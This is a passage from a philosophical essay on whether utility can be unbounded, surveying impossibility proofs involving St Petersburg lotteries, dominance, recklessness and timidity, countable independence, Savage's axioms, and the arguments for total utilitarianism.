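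Now we leave the first prize by itself and group the others as (−2, 7), (−14, 31) and so on. The first prize is worth 1. Each group is also worth 1, since 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 7 = 1, 2/3 × (−14) + 1/3 × 31 = 1, and so on. Every part is at least as good as X1, so the whole lottery is too. By transitivity, X0 is at least as good as X1, which contradicts our initial assumption that it is worse.

The numbers make the groups easy to check, but the proof relies only on the comparisons. Christiano chooses −2 because it is bad enough to offset 1, then 7 because it is good enough to bring the next group up to X1, and continues this way along the list.

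Suppose someone holds this lottery and it has been drawn, but she hasn't seen the result. One friend offers to tell her which group of the first kind the result belongs to. Whatever he says, she will then be willing to exchange the lottery for nothing. A second friend offers to tell her which group of the second kind it belongs to, and whatever he says, she will then insist on at least a trillion happy lives in exchange. She knows all this in advance, so she could reason from either offer to what she should accept now, but the two conclusions contradict each other.

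She can't avoid this by saying that the lottery isn't comparable with anything. Christiano doesn't assume completeness, but weak dominance requires the comparison. If every part of the lottery is at least as good as a trillion happy lives, she has to accept that the whole lottery is too.

Weakening dominance further doesn't help much either. What Christiano called very weak dominance requires only a safety margin. If every part of a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture must be better than anything worse than that outcome. This still leads to a contradiction if we multiply every value in the table by three. One grouping then gives parts that are all worth 3, which is better than 2, so the lottery must be better than 1.5. The other gives parts that are all worth 0, which is worse than 1, so by the mirror image of the principle the lottery must also be worse than 1.5. Larger multiples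 would give the same contradiction for as wide a margin as we like.

One way to avoid the symmetric condition is to let utility be unbounded in only one direction, for example by holding that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. Christiano didn't find this intuitively appealing, and the earlier one-sided results still apply, since the same proofs work if we exchange good and bad. He also described someone who thinks pleasure and suffering are both unlimited but never trades one against the other. This person first minimises expected suffering and considers pleasure only to break ties, so no amount of pleasure can offset additional suffering. This view also avoids the symmetric condition, but a total utilitarian can't accept it, because adding up welfare means that enough happy lives outweigh any number of miserable ones.

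### Mixing things that are equally good

Christiano later became more sympathetic to people who reject dominance, even in its weaker forms. He still thought giving it up would be jarring, but he could imagine doing so. He therefore added another result to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* that uses a principle he found harder to deny. Under this principle, which he called indifference to homogeneous mixtures, a person who is indifferent between a sure outcome X and each of several lotteries should also be indifferent between X and any mixture of those lotteries.

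The proof also assumes transitivity, the condition on intermediate mixtures, and prizes that offset each other exactly. The prizes are worth 1, −2, 4, −8, 16, …, again with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, …, which are the terms of the Alternating St Petersburg Game halved.

If we group the prizes as (1, −2), (4, −8) and so on, every group is exactly as good as X0, so by the new principle the lottery is too. But if we instead set the first prize aside and group the rest as (−2, 4), (−8, 16) and so on, each group is again exactly as good as X0, so together they are as good as X0. The lottery is then an even chance of X1 or something as good as X0. Since X1 is better than X0, the lottery must also be better than X0.

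The principle is hard to object to directly. Someone who would trade any of the possible lotteries for X, and X for any of them, seems to have no reason to care which one she gets. But the principle doesn't follow from weak dominance alone in every setting, and Christiano said only that violating it felt stranger to him. The result is most useful against someone who rejects dominance because it leads to unending improvements, since this proof reaches a contradiction without improving or worsening any of the groups.

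### The lotteries that the proofs take for granted

All these results assume that a person has preferences over lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. Soares challenged this, objecting that Christiano relied on an unlisted assumption that any infinite sequence of lotteries can be combined into a new lottery. Christiano replied that he had assumed even more, and had said at the start that his theorems are about preferences over every probability distribution on the set of outcomes. He agreed that a defender of unbounded utility could plausibly reject this premise, and thought she should go further and stop ranking lotteries at all. Allowing only lotteries with finitely many possible prizes seemed to him to give up the spirit of unbounded utility, unless it led to something even stranger.

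Christiano concluded that no preferences over all lotteries correspond to an unbounded utility function. The theorems don't show that unbounded utility is incoherent in every setting, though, and he allowed that "maximise an unbounded utility function" might still describe well how someone chooses in a narrower range of cases.

On the other hand, the proofs don't use most of the lotteries they assume. The symmetric proof needs only one infinite lottery, the pairs of prizes it contains and a few sure outcomes. A person who thinks her uncertainty about the future has that form faces the contradiction even if she refuses to consider any stranger lottery. Christiano thought his own beliefs about the number of happy people were like this, at least in having no finite expected value. Soares wasn't convinced but agreed that the question was central to their disagreement.

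Christiano also noticed a problem with the easiest solution, which is to reject unbounded utilities. The other conditions are rules that we might expect any reasonable person to follow, but this one describes what a particular person wants. If someone does want more happy lives without limit, a theorem can't show that she doesn't. One commenter answered that it is easy to claim to have unbounded utility without ever making decisions that way, and that when the claim conflicts with basic principles of choice, we should re-examine the claim. That seems right as advice to someone who has no reason for the claim, but a utilitarian has one, because she thinks each additional life matters as much as the last.

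### Could we stop ranking lotteries?

Christiano thought the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utility was to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty and stop trying to have preferences over lotteries. He pointed out that there are no lotteries at the most basic level of reality. A person faces an uncertain state of affairs, and a probability distribution is one way to describe it. She could have preferences about uncertain states of affairs directly and then look for a new theory to analyse them, though Christiano didn't supply one.

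A modest version of this idea, that two situations with the same probabilities can differ in value, is enough to answer the first proof. The conclusion that a lottery is better than itself depends on treating the situations before and after the exchange as the same lottery because their probabilities are the same. Without that assumption, it follows only that one situation is better than another with the same odds. Seidenfeld and colleagues' result about gambles with the same distribution already gave us a reason to allow this. The modest version also answers the proof with L and M, because it lets us deny that L must be as good as every other arrangement with the same odds.

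This suggestion doesn't answer the symmetric proof, which compares a single lottery with X0 and X1 and involves no exchange of prizes. Even if we suppose that a particular coin decides the result and that the two friends are talking about the same tosses, the two groupings still give incompatible answers. To avoid them, the new theory would have to deny either that a 2/3 chance of one prize and a 1/3 chance of another settles how good a group is, or that the groups settle how good the whole is. Denying the first would mean giving up ordinary probabilities even for choices between two prizes. Denying the second means rejecting dominance, which a person could do while still using probabilities. So for a utilitarian who counts both happiness and misery, the suggestion works only in its most drastic form.

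A commenter proposed a less drastic one, in which a person's beliefs are a sequence of lotteries with finite support. She moves to the next lottery in the sequence as she thinks of more possible universes. Two people could arrive at the same probability for every universe through different sequences, and the theory could treat them differently. Christiano agreed that this was the kind of richer structure he had in mind, although he didn't find this example very compelling.

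He wanted to know what in a person's knowledge determines the extra structure in any such proposal, and whether sensible preferences over the richer objects exist. The symmetric lottery shows why the first question is hard to answer. If she considers the prizes two at a time, and gives all the remaining probability to X0, the expected value is 0 at every stage. If she starts with the first prize and then adds two at a time, the expected value is 0.5, 0.875, 0.969 and so on, approaching 1. Her evidence about the prizes is the same in both cases. Unless something in that evidence favours one sequence, she determines the expected value by choosing a sequence. The commenter came to regard the sequences as an ugly hack, partly because it isn't clear how to mix two of them.

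Any replacement for probability must also explain why probability works so well elsewhere. Soares said he was confident about using probabilities and utilities in everyday reasoning, once he had divided the world into a small number of possibilities. Another commenter said he would be astonished if a completely different theory turned out to be satisfactory. His scepticism is reasonable, since nobody in the discussion offered such a theory.

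Even a successful replacement might not remove every difficulty with unbounded utility. In *Lotteries and Menus*, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1976) argued that the logical challenge arises equally without lotteries, when people choose from menus of outcomes that they can only rank from worse to better. For example, suppose a woman who prefers more happy lives to fewer may choose any finite number of them. Whatever number she names, she could have named a larger one, so every choice is a mistake by her own standards. Her preferences are consistent and she faces no uncertainty, but she can't choose the best option because there isn't one.

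## Which principles of rational choice conflict with unbounded utility, and why accept them?

A defender of unbounded utility can escape most of Christiano's proofs by rejecting dominance over mixtures. How serious a drawback this is depends on why people accept the principle and what else they would have to give up with it. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) uses a series of trades in which every prize is finite to show that problems arise even without infinite lotteries.

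### A chain of good trades

A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he offers further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Exchanges accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
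| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent and makes her expected number of happy years almost ten times as large. But if she accepts all 50,000, she will almost certainly die immediately.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any way of ranking lotteries must have at least one of these features:

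- Recklessness: for any prize, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is a larger finite prize that is better at that probability than the original prize is for sure.
- Timidity: for any percentage, however small, there is some prize and some probability such that no finite increase in the prize makes up for cutting the probability by that percentage.
- Intransitivity: some lottery A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

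Suppose the woman isn't timid. Then there is some percentage, say 0.1%, such that a large enough prize always makes up for cutting the probability by that much, though the prize may have to grow by far more than a factor of ten. The same percentage has to work at every step, because if the cuts had to shrink from 0.1% to 0.01% to 0.001% and so on, her chance of winning would always stay above 99.8%. With a fixed percentage, her chance eventually falls below any level we choose. If her preferences are also transitive, she prefers the last ticket to the first, so she is reckless.

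She might refuse the later trades because she would get bored after enough centuries, but boredom would give her no reason to refuse if the devil offered lives saved or years in which civilisation flourishes. Refusing those trades also has drawbacks, such as letting events in distant galaxies affect which policy is best. The same choice arises with bad outcomes, where a reckless person would accept 1,000 years of misery for sure to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough period of misery.

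If we rank lotteries by expected utility, recklessness about a good means that its utility has no upper limit, and timidity means that it has one. More caution about risk doesn't necessarily prevent recklessness. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person can treat a one-in-a-million chance of a prize as if it were one in a trillion. If utility is unbounded, some prize is still large enough to tempt her, though it needs a million times as much utility as it would without her caution.

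Being unsure which view is right may not prevent recklessness either. Suppose someone is 99% confident that extra lives have limited value and 1% confident in total utilitarianism, and she averages the two views' verdicts as if they were utilities. Total utilitarianism's contribution still grows without limit as the number of lives grows, so the average does too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty this way and gives any credence to recklessness must be reckless herself.

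### Better than every possible result

Recklessness means taking long shots, which might be acceptable by itself, but it also conflicts with two principles for comparing lotteries by their outcomes. Under the first, if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, A should be at least as good as B. Under the second, if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A should be better than B.

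If we measure outcomes in trillions of happy lives, and value is linear in population, then a 1/2 chance of 3 is better than 1 for sure. A 1/4 chance of 13 is better than 3 for sure, and a 1/8 chance of 105 is better than 13 for sure. We can continue this sequence forever and combine the chances into one lottery, with a 1/2 chance of 3, a 1/4 chance of 13, a 1/8 chance of 105 and so on.

This lottery always turns out at least as well as a 1/8 chance of 105 with nobody otherwise, so it is at least as good as that gamble. It is therefore better than 13 for sure. In the same way, it is better than 105 and every other prize on the list. So the lottery is better than every outcome it could have, and by the second comparison it is better than itself.

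We used expected values to choose the prizes, but the construction requires only recklessness. Someone who follows Buchak's theory with an unbounded utility function can also build such a lottery, using prizes that grow faster than these.

A reckless man also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for sure. If he would give up a good life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite number of years, he should be at least as willing to give it up for the same chance of living for ever, and this applies to every probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas point out that strong enough evidence against a particular finite long shot would persuade him to drop it, but he would keep pursuing an infinite reward unless he were certain he couldn't get it.

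### Infinitely many possibilities

Christiano's dominance principle applies only when every part of a mixture improves. Russell and Isaacs use a stronger principle, countable independence. It applies to two lists of lotteries, possibly infinite, that are each mixed using the same probabilities. If every lottery on the second list is at least as good as its counterpart on the first, the second mixture is at least as good as the first. If at least one is also better and has a positive probability, the second mixture is better.

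For finite lists, this follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing lotteries, which standard expected utility theory accepts. For infinite lists, it rules out any lottery that is better than each of its outcomes. If L is such a lottery, we can treat it as a mixture of its outcomes and replace each outcome with L itself. The result is still L, because a lottery that always leads to L is L. But every replacement was an improvement, so countable independence implies that L is better than itself.

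Someone could accept the principle only for finite lists of possibilities, but Russell and Isaacs reply that some of the best arguments for it don't depend on the number of possibilities. People who violate the finite principle can follow their own preferences at every stage and still carry out a plan that was certain to turn out worse than another they could have followed. They may also pay to avoid learning something relevant to their choice, or reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more than they do. These problems are just as bad when the question they might learn about has infinitely many possible answers, as many ordinary questions do, such as what is outside a window.

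The argument won't persuade people who reject the finite principle, as Buchak does. It is aimed at those who accept expected utility theory for ordinary choices and hope to extend it to St Petersburg lotteries.

### Swapping a prize you have already won

The organiser of a St Petersburg game offers a woman with a ticket the same deal that the government accepted in Christiano's example. He tells her what she has won (2, 4, 8 or more units of utility) and lets her swap it for a coin toss that gets her a new ticket on heads and nothing on tails.

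Like the government, she will swap whatever he tells her, because half a chance of a new ticket is better than any finite prize.

| Probability | She keeps her prize | She swaps her prize | She pays 2 units for silence and keeps her prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| … | … | … | … |

Swapping might leave her better off on a particular occasion, but it halves her chance of reaching each prize level. So keeping the prize stochastically dominates her plan to swap, although she prefers each swap when the time comes.

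If she foresees this, she can pay the organiser not to tell her the result. As long as she doesn't know it, she will refuse the swap, because a full ticket is better than half a chance of one. She should pay 2 units for his silence, because that gives her the payoffs in the last column, which are as good as those from swapping in the first two rows and better in all the others. But if she had listened to him and kept the prize, she would have been 2 units better off however the coin landed.

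The organiser can also use her preferences to take as much from her as he likes. He tells her she has won 16 units, and she swaps. Before he tosses the second coin, he offers to turn her half chance into a full ticket for 2 units. The table shows that this is a good deal for her, so she accepts. She now has an undrawn St Petersburg ticket, just as she did at the start, but is 2 units poorer. He draws the new ticket and begins again. She loses 2 units each round whatever numbers come up, so after 100 rounds she has lost 200.

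An expected utility theorist may think half a chance of the ticket is as good as the whole ticket, and so wouldn't pay for the upgrade. But she would give up her 16 units and pay 2 more for a full ticket, so the organiser can still repeat the trick.

She could avoid all this by deciding in advance to keep her prize and sticking to the decision. Russell and Isaacs regard this kind of solution as giving up, because she would let decision theory guide her only once and ignore it afterwards. Some philosophers would say that she makes no mistake at any single moment, and that her earlier and later selves are like two players whose sensible choices together produce a bad result. That may be right, but the same reasoning would equally excuse people who lose money by violating the finite principle.

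### Preferences that avoid the problem

Russell and Isaacs also show which preferences satisfy countable independence. They assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Countable independence then holds exactly when the finite version holds and there is no endless sequence of lotteries, each at least twice as good as the one before. ("Twice as good" means that an even chance of the better lottery, with some fixed baseline otherwise, is at least as good as the worse lottery for sure.)

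This is close to bounded utility, but it allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. For example, it allows the preferences of the person in Christiano's example, who puts heaven first and considers an ordinary future only to break ties. No finite number is high enough to be heaven's utility, but she can give each outcome a pair of numbers, one for heaven and one for an ordinary future.

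In general, a person whose preferences satisfy countable independence can assign each outcome a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two lotteries, she calculates the probability-weighted average of the first numbers for each lottery. If the averages are equal, she moves on to the second numbers, and so on until she finds a difference. For example, she could give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but she couldn't treat every day as infinitely more important than the one before.

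This doesn't help a total utilitarian, who counts 2 trillion happy lives as twice as good as 1 trillion, 4 trillion as twice as good as 2 trillion, and so on without end.

### Savage's axioms

The statistician Leonard Savage adopted axioms that rule out unbounded utility without realising that they did. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he showed how to derive probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between acts, where an act specifies an outcome for every possible state of the world. His first six axioms lead to expected utility for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and he added a seventh to cover acts with infinitely many. Roughly, under the seventh axiom, an act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could have, and it is no better than the other if it is no better than any of those outcomes.

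Peter Fishburn later proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) that these axioms imply bounded utility. His proof uses lotteries like St Petersburg to show that with unbounded utility, the axioms would both require and forbid the same preference.

Two tickets that depend on the same coin tosses illustrate the conflict. Ticket A is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket. Ticket B is identical except that it pays 3 units instead of 2 if the first toss is heads. A is better than any single outcome, including every possible outcome of B, so Savage's seventh axiom implies that A is at least as good as B. But B pays more half the time and the same amount otherwise, so his other axioms imply that B is better. Bounded utility avoids this conflict because no lottery is then better than all of its outcomes.

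The online post *Utility need not be bounded* traces the problem to a different part of Savage's theory, the assumption that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act. This assumption brings St Petersburg lotteries into the theory as soon as utility is unbounded. The post compares it to assuming that every curve has a definite area under it. The sine curve goes up and down for ever, so the total area under it is undefined, but nobody concludes that numbers must have an upper limit. The post proposes weaker axioms that allow unbounded utility and the ordinary St Petersburg lottery but exclude games like the Alternating St Petersburg Game.

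A commenter compared excluding some games to claiming a perfect voting system after excluding every election in which it fails. Some people think they might face one of the excluded games, and they have preferences about it. The reply was that nobody can have preferences about everything and still satisfy every reasonable condition.

*Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms that avoid the problem by covering only sets of lotteries with finite expected utility. Some of these lotteries have infinitely many prizes with no upper limit. For example, if the coin landed heads two thirds of the time, a game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on would be worth exactly 4 units. Someone who faces only lotteries like this can consistently maximise an unbounded utility function.

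Savage's axioms alone don't prove that a rational person's utility must be bounded. But the alternatives to bounded utility limit which lotteries a person considers. She can decline to play a coin game, but if her beliefs about how many people will ever live already give an infinite expected value, she needs to change those beliefs or find a theory that covers them.

### Does it matter that nobody can offer the lottery?

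No organiser could promise prizes of unlimited size, so nobody will lose money in the way described. But Russell and Isaacs think that the plans a person would endorse matter, not only what she will actually do. Her preferences can be at fault even if no one exploits them.

The problem can also arise without an organiser, if a utilitarian's beliefs about the future population have the form of a St Petersburg lottery. Suppose a physicist is about to discover exactly how many happy lives there will be. Any finite answer, even 10^1000, will disappoint the utilitarian, because it is worse than the lottery she thought she faced. She knows this in advance, yet knowing it doesn't make her think the future is any worse.

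Infinite cases may also call for weaker principles. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that, in such cases, rationality doesn't always require us to avoid dominated options. If there are infinitely many plans, each may be worse than some other, so we can't blame a person for choosing one that isn't the best. This is a good defence of someone who has to name a number of happy lives and could always have named a larger one, but not of the woman with the ticket, who has only a few plans to choose from. She can keep her prize, and no other plan dominates that one.

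### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, instead accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He imagines a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition is that the donor should save the life, but he thinks we should distrust that intuition.

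Studies have found that people handle small probabilities badly. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to doubt our intuitions about tiny probabilities, though they don't show that recklessness is correct. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that no tenable view can satisfy the intuitions against recklessness in every case.

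Wilkinson also considers the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that maximising expected value usually works out well if you do it often enough, but nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, which depends on the choices of countless people. If they all take long shots, some will succeed. This is convincing when the gambles are independent, but donations to the positronium research are not, because every donor fails if the laws of physics rule out the computers.

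Wilkinson's positive case starts with a chain of trades like the devil's. He admits that someone might refuse one of the trades and consider this a minor drawback of avoiding recklessness, so he adds arguments that don't depend on the chain. If one lottery is at least as good as another, multiplying all the payoffs in both by the same number shouldn't change this. Yet a person whose utility is bounded might prefer a 90% chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain, but prefer the certain option when both numbers of lives are multiplied by 10^30. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects recklessness must either let the scale of the payoffs matter in this way or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

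He also argues that without recklessness, which of two options is better can depend on events that neither will affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, and that people who reject recklessness will often fail to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines this last argument, along with a related one from Beckstead and Thomas about distant places and times.

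Reckless people can also be accused of ignoring what they know they would think if they learned more. The woman with the St Petersburg ticket knows that she will prefer the half chance once she learns her prize, whatever it turns out to be, but she doesn't prefer it now. Wilkinson could answer that we should follow our better-informed preferences only when there are finitely many things we might learn. He would then need a reason for that restriction, which Russell and Isaacs think is missing.

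Even so, Russell and Isaacs are not sure that countable independence is right. They discuss a man called Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension is long enough. His preferences seem perfectly reasonable, and Russell and Isaacs find similar preferences about saving large numbers of people even harder to reject. But these preferences imply that there is a St Petersburg lottery over lifespans that he would take over any finite lifespan, and that he will pay to avoid finding out how long it gives him.

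## Does the case for adding up everyone's welfare survive unbounded lotteries?

A total utilitarian thinks everyone else should agree that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, so she needs reasons for adding up welfare, whereas Methuselah can want a longer life without an argument. The usual reasons start from modest ideas about fairness and risk, but these ideas conflict with stochastic dominance when population size has no upper limit. Under stochastic dominance, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

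### Why add up welfare?

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up everyone's welfare in 1955. He assumed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold both for what is good for each person and for what is good overall. He also assumed that if one option gives everyone prospects at least as good as another does, it is at least as good overall. He proved that, for a fixed group of people, overall utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

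A small example shows where the adding comes from. One policy tosses a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets 10 units of welfare, and the other gets nothing. A second policy tosses a coin to decide whether both get 10 or both get nothing. Each of them has a half chance of 10 under either policy, so on Harsanyi's assumptions the policies are equally good. If the outcome where both get nothing has value 0, it follows that

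value of 10 for Ann alone + value of 10 for Bob alone = value of 10 for both.

Some egalitarians reject this because the first policy always leaves one person worse off than the other. But many non-utilitarians accept the underlying principle that an option can't be better overall if it makes no difference to anyone's prospects.

Another argument for adding up welfare is that the value of a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5. If the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, having the child is good when everyone else who ever lives averages 4, and bad when they average 6. The couple might therefore need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was absurd. A total utilitarian avoids this problem because the Egyptians add the same amount to the total whether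 or not the couple has the child.

These arguments rely on versions of three principles:

- Impartiality: replacing one person with another who is equally well off doesn't change how good an outcome is.
- Anteriority: two lotteries are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, if they exist, the same chance of reaching each level of welfare.
- Separability: one lottery is better than another exactly when it is still better after we add the same distant population to both, even if we don't know how large that population is.

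Impartiality and anteriority give a reason to make utility linear in population. Suppose a coin decides which of two planets will have a trillion happy people. Now suppose it instead decides whether both planets will have a trillion or neither will. Every possible person has a half chance of existing in each case, so by anteriority the two lotteries are equally good. By impartiality, it doesn't matter which planet the people live on, so the first lottery is as good as a trillion happy lives for sure. The second is a half chance of 2 trillion, so a half chance of twice as many lives is as good as the original number for certain.

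### Jupiter and Saturn

In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) describes a case in which a St Petersburg lottery decides how many people are created. God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and counts the tosses. She picks a red or a blue button at random and presses it. Saturn's representative has arranged for the blue button to create 2 people on Saturn if there was one toss, 4 if there were two, 8 if there were three, and so on. Jupiter's representative must choose which button will create the same number of people on Jupiter. All the new people would be equally happy.

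If she chooses red, exactly one planet will get new people. If she chooses blue, either both will or neither will.

| | She chooses red | She chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first two possible people on each planet exist | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the third and fourth exist | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the fifth to eighth exist | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| … | … | … |
| Chance of 0 new people in total | 0 | 1/2 |
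| Chance of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance of 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| … | … | … |

The top half of the table is the same for both buttons, so they are equally good by anteriority. But impartiality lets us ignore who the new people are and consider only how many there will be. Compared with red, blue replaces a half chance of two happy people with a half chance of nobody and leaves every other chance unchanged. If two extra happy people make the world better, red stochastically dominates blue and is therefore better, which contradicts the conclusion that the buttons are equally good.

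The totals match those of the St Petersburg lottery with doubled prizes and a half chance of playing. As in Christiano's first proof, the contradiction disappears if the list of prizes is finite. If God always stopped after three tosses, only blue would offer a 1/8 chance of creating 16 people, and both buttons would create 4 people on average.

Goodsell needs only a few other premises. Equal goodness is transitive. Any finite group of people could exist at any levels of welfare, and there are infinitely many possible people. Any infinite list of probabilities that add up to 1 can be paired with any list of outcomes to make a lottery. Finally, there must be some finite population that becomes better or worse when we add two people at some level of welfare. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can accept this last premise if she thinks that two horribly miserable lives would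 make the world worse. The proof doesn't assume that utility is linear in population, that a single life can be arbitrarily good, or that infinitely many people could exist at once.

Goodsell concludes that we should give up anteriority. The choice of button then matters even though it makes no difference to any possible person's prospects. The right choice also depends on what happens on Saturn, since Jupiter's representative should choose blue if Saturn's had chosen red. So events she can't affect are relevant to her choice, and Parfit's complaint about Egyptology is no longer a decisive objection to the average view.

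We could instead restrict anteriority to lotteries in which only finitely many possible people might exist. This is consistent with the other premises, but it still conflicts with total utilitarianism and stochastic dominance if there is no limit to how good a single life can be. Suppose Ann and Bob both receive the result of one St Petersburg game, so that their total is 4, 8, 16 and so on. Replacing their prizes with the linked tickets Y and Z from earlier would leave each person's odds unchanged but always raise the total by 2 units. A total utilitarian can avoid this conflict by limiting how good one life can be, because total welfare could still grow without limit as the number of lives grows. But the restricted version of anteriority wouldn't cover a future in which any number of people might exist.

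### A distant galaxy

Russell uses similar linked lotteries against separability. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery over happy lives, with a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7, and so on). W is clearly better than either. Separability then implies that W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than X here and Y there.

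Now suppose an extra coin decides which of X and Y gives one life. The other gives one less than twice what W gives. If W gives 8, for example, one of X and Y gives 1 and the other gives 15, for a total of 16. Two copies of W also give 16. The totals match however the coins land, so the pair of Ws is better than a pair that always turns out equally good.

In its general form, the theorem has three premises: stochastic dominance, separability, and a principle Russell calls compensation. Compensation is the principle that, for any good outcome here and any good outcome in the distant galaxy, some outcome here alone is as good as both together, and so is some outcome there alone. Anyone who is impartial about where people live should accept this, because we can imagine moving everyone to one place. A person could keep separability by holding that the value in a galaxy has an upper limit, so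 that no number of extra lives there could make up for a large loss here, but then it would matter where people lived.

This also weakens an argument for recklessness. Option A, a 99% chance of a quadrillion happy lives, is obviously better than option B, a 1% chance of a trillion. Suppose B would succeed exactly when A would fail, and a distant galaxy will contain a trillion happy lives exactly when A would succeed. Counting that galaxy, A gives a 99% chance of slightly more than a quadrillion lives, and B gives a trillion for certain. By separability, A is still better. Beckstead and Thomas used this reasoning to argue that timid people must let distant galaxies influence their choices, and repeating the trade leads to recklessness.

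The argument uses only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and Russell notes that separability for those lotteries is consistent with stochastic dominance. But he also proves that if separability holds for all lotteries, recklessness is false, given some modest further assumptions. So anyone who defends recklessness by appealing to separability has to explain why it should hold for lotteries with a million possible outcomes but fail for those with infinitely many. Russell leaves open whether there is a good explanation.

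### Do the arguments for utilitarianism undermine themselves?

One could conclude that a utilitarian can't use these arguments without undermining her own view. If she applies anteriority and separability to every lottery, she has to reject stochastic dominance or impartiality. If she restricts them, she has to justify the restriction, or the arguments for adding become much weaker. Russell's view is milder. He thinks maximising expected total welfare is still a consistent option but no longer an unusually principled one, because it satisfies only restricted versions of the principles that made it attractive.

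The utilitarian can reply that ideas often work well within limits. Riemann's discovery that reordering an infinite sum can change its value gave nobody a reason to distrust finite sums. She can also explain where the limit lies. When the expected total is finite, we get the same answer whether we add up welfare person by person or outcome by outcome, so two lotteries that are the same for every person have the same expected total. This is a good explanation of why the restricted principles are safe for someone who already ranks lotteries by expected total welfare. But it assumes that we should rank them that way, so it can't also be an argument for doing so. Goodsell thinks that finding an independent reason to restrict anteriority will be difficult but not hopeless.

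She can also point out that her rivals have the same problem. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) describe a hotel with infinitely many guests, divided into a red team and a blue team. Each team has groups of 2 people, 16 people, 512 people and so on, with 2^(n²) people in group n. In one game, a coin toss picks the winning team. The coin is then tossed until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, everyone in group n of the winning team gets one cake. In the other game, no team is picked, and the coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If that takes n + 1 tosses, everyone in group n of both teams gets one cake, and if the first toss is heads, nobody gets any.

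| First heads on toss | Cakes if one team wins | Cakes if both teams can win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Every guest has the same chance of cake in both games. For example, someone in group 1 has a 1/4 chance, and someone in group 2 has a 1/8 chance. Yet the game with one winning team always hands out more cake. If we judge the games by each person's prospects, they are equally good, even though one is certain to have a better outcome.

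The example assumes that a guest doesn't care which coin tosses win her the cake, as long as her chance is the same. Someone could reject this by holding that lotteries with the same odds can differ in value, which was one answer to Christiano's first proof. But the general theorem assumes less, and it doesn't require adding up welfare. Hong and Russell assume that we can make up for any loss to a finite group by giving large enough benefits to some other finite group, which many egalitarians could accept. Their only assumption about each person's own chances is that a good enough prize can make up for losing another prize that was no more likely. Buchak's cautious theory and many theories that ignore tiny probabilities satisfy this condition.

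So the theorems don't show that a rival theory is better. But giving up anteriority or separability would weaken the case for utilitarianism more than the case for some of its rivals, because much of the case for utilitarianism rests on those principles. Someone who gives priority to people who end up badly off may already deny that two lotteries are equally good whenever each person has the same prospects in both.

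### Should we blame the lotteries?

One tempting response is that infinity causes paradoxes everywhere and ethics should ignore them. For example, suppose someone picks two whole numbers, and every positive whole number is equally likely each time. Neither pick seems more likely to be the larger. But if we learn that the first is 2 trillion, or any other number, we should be almost certain that the second is larger, since only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first.

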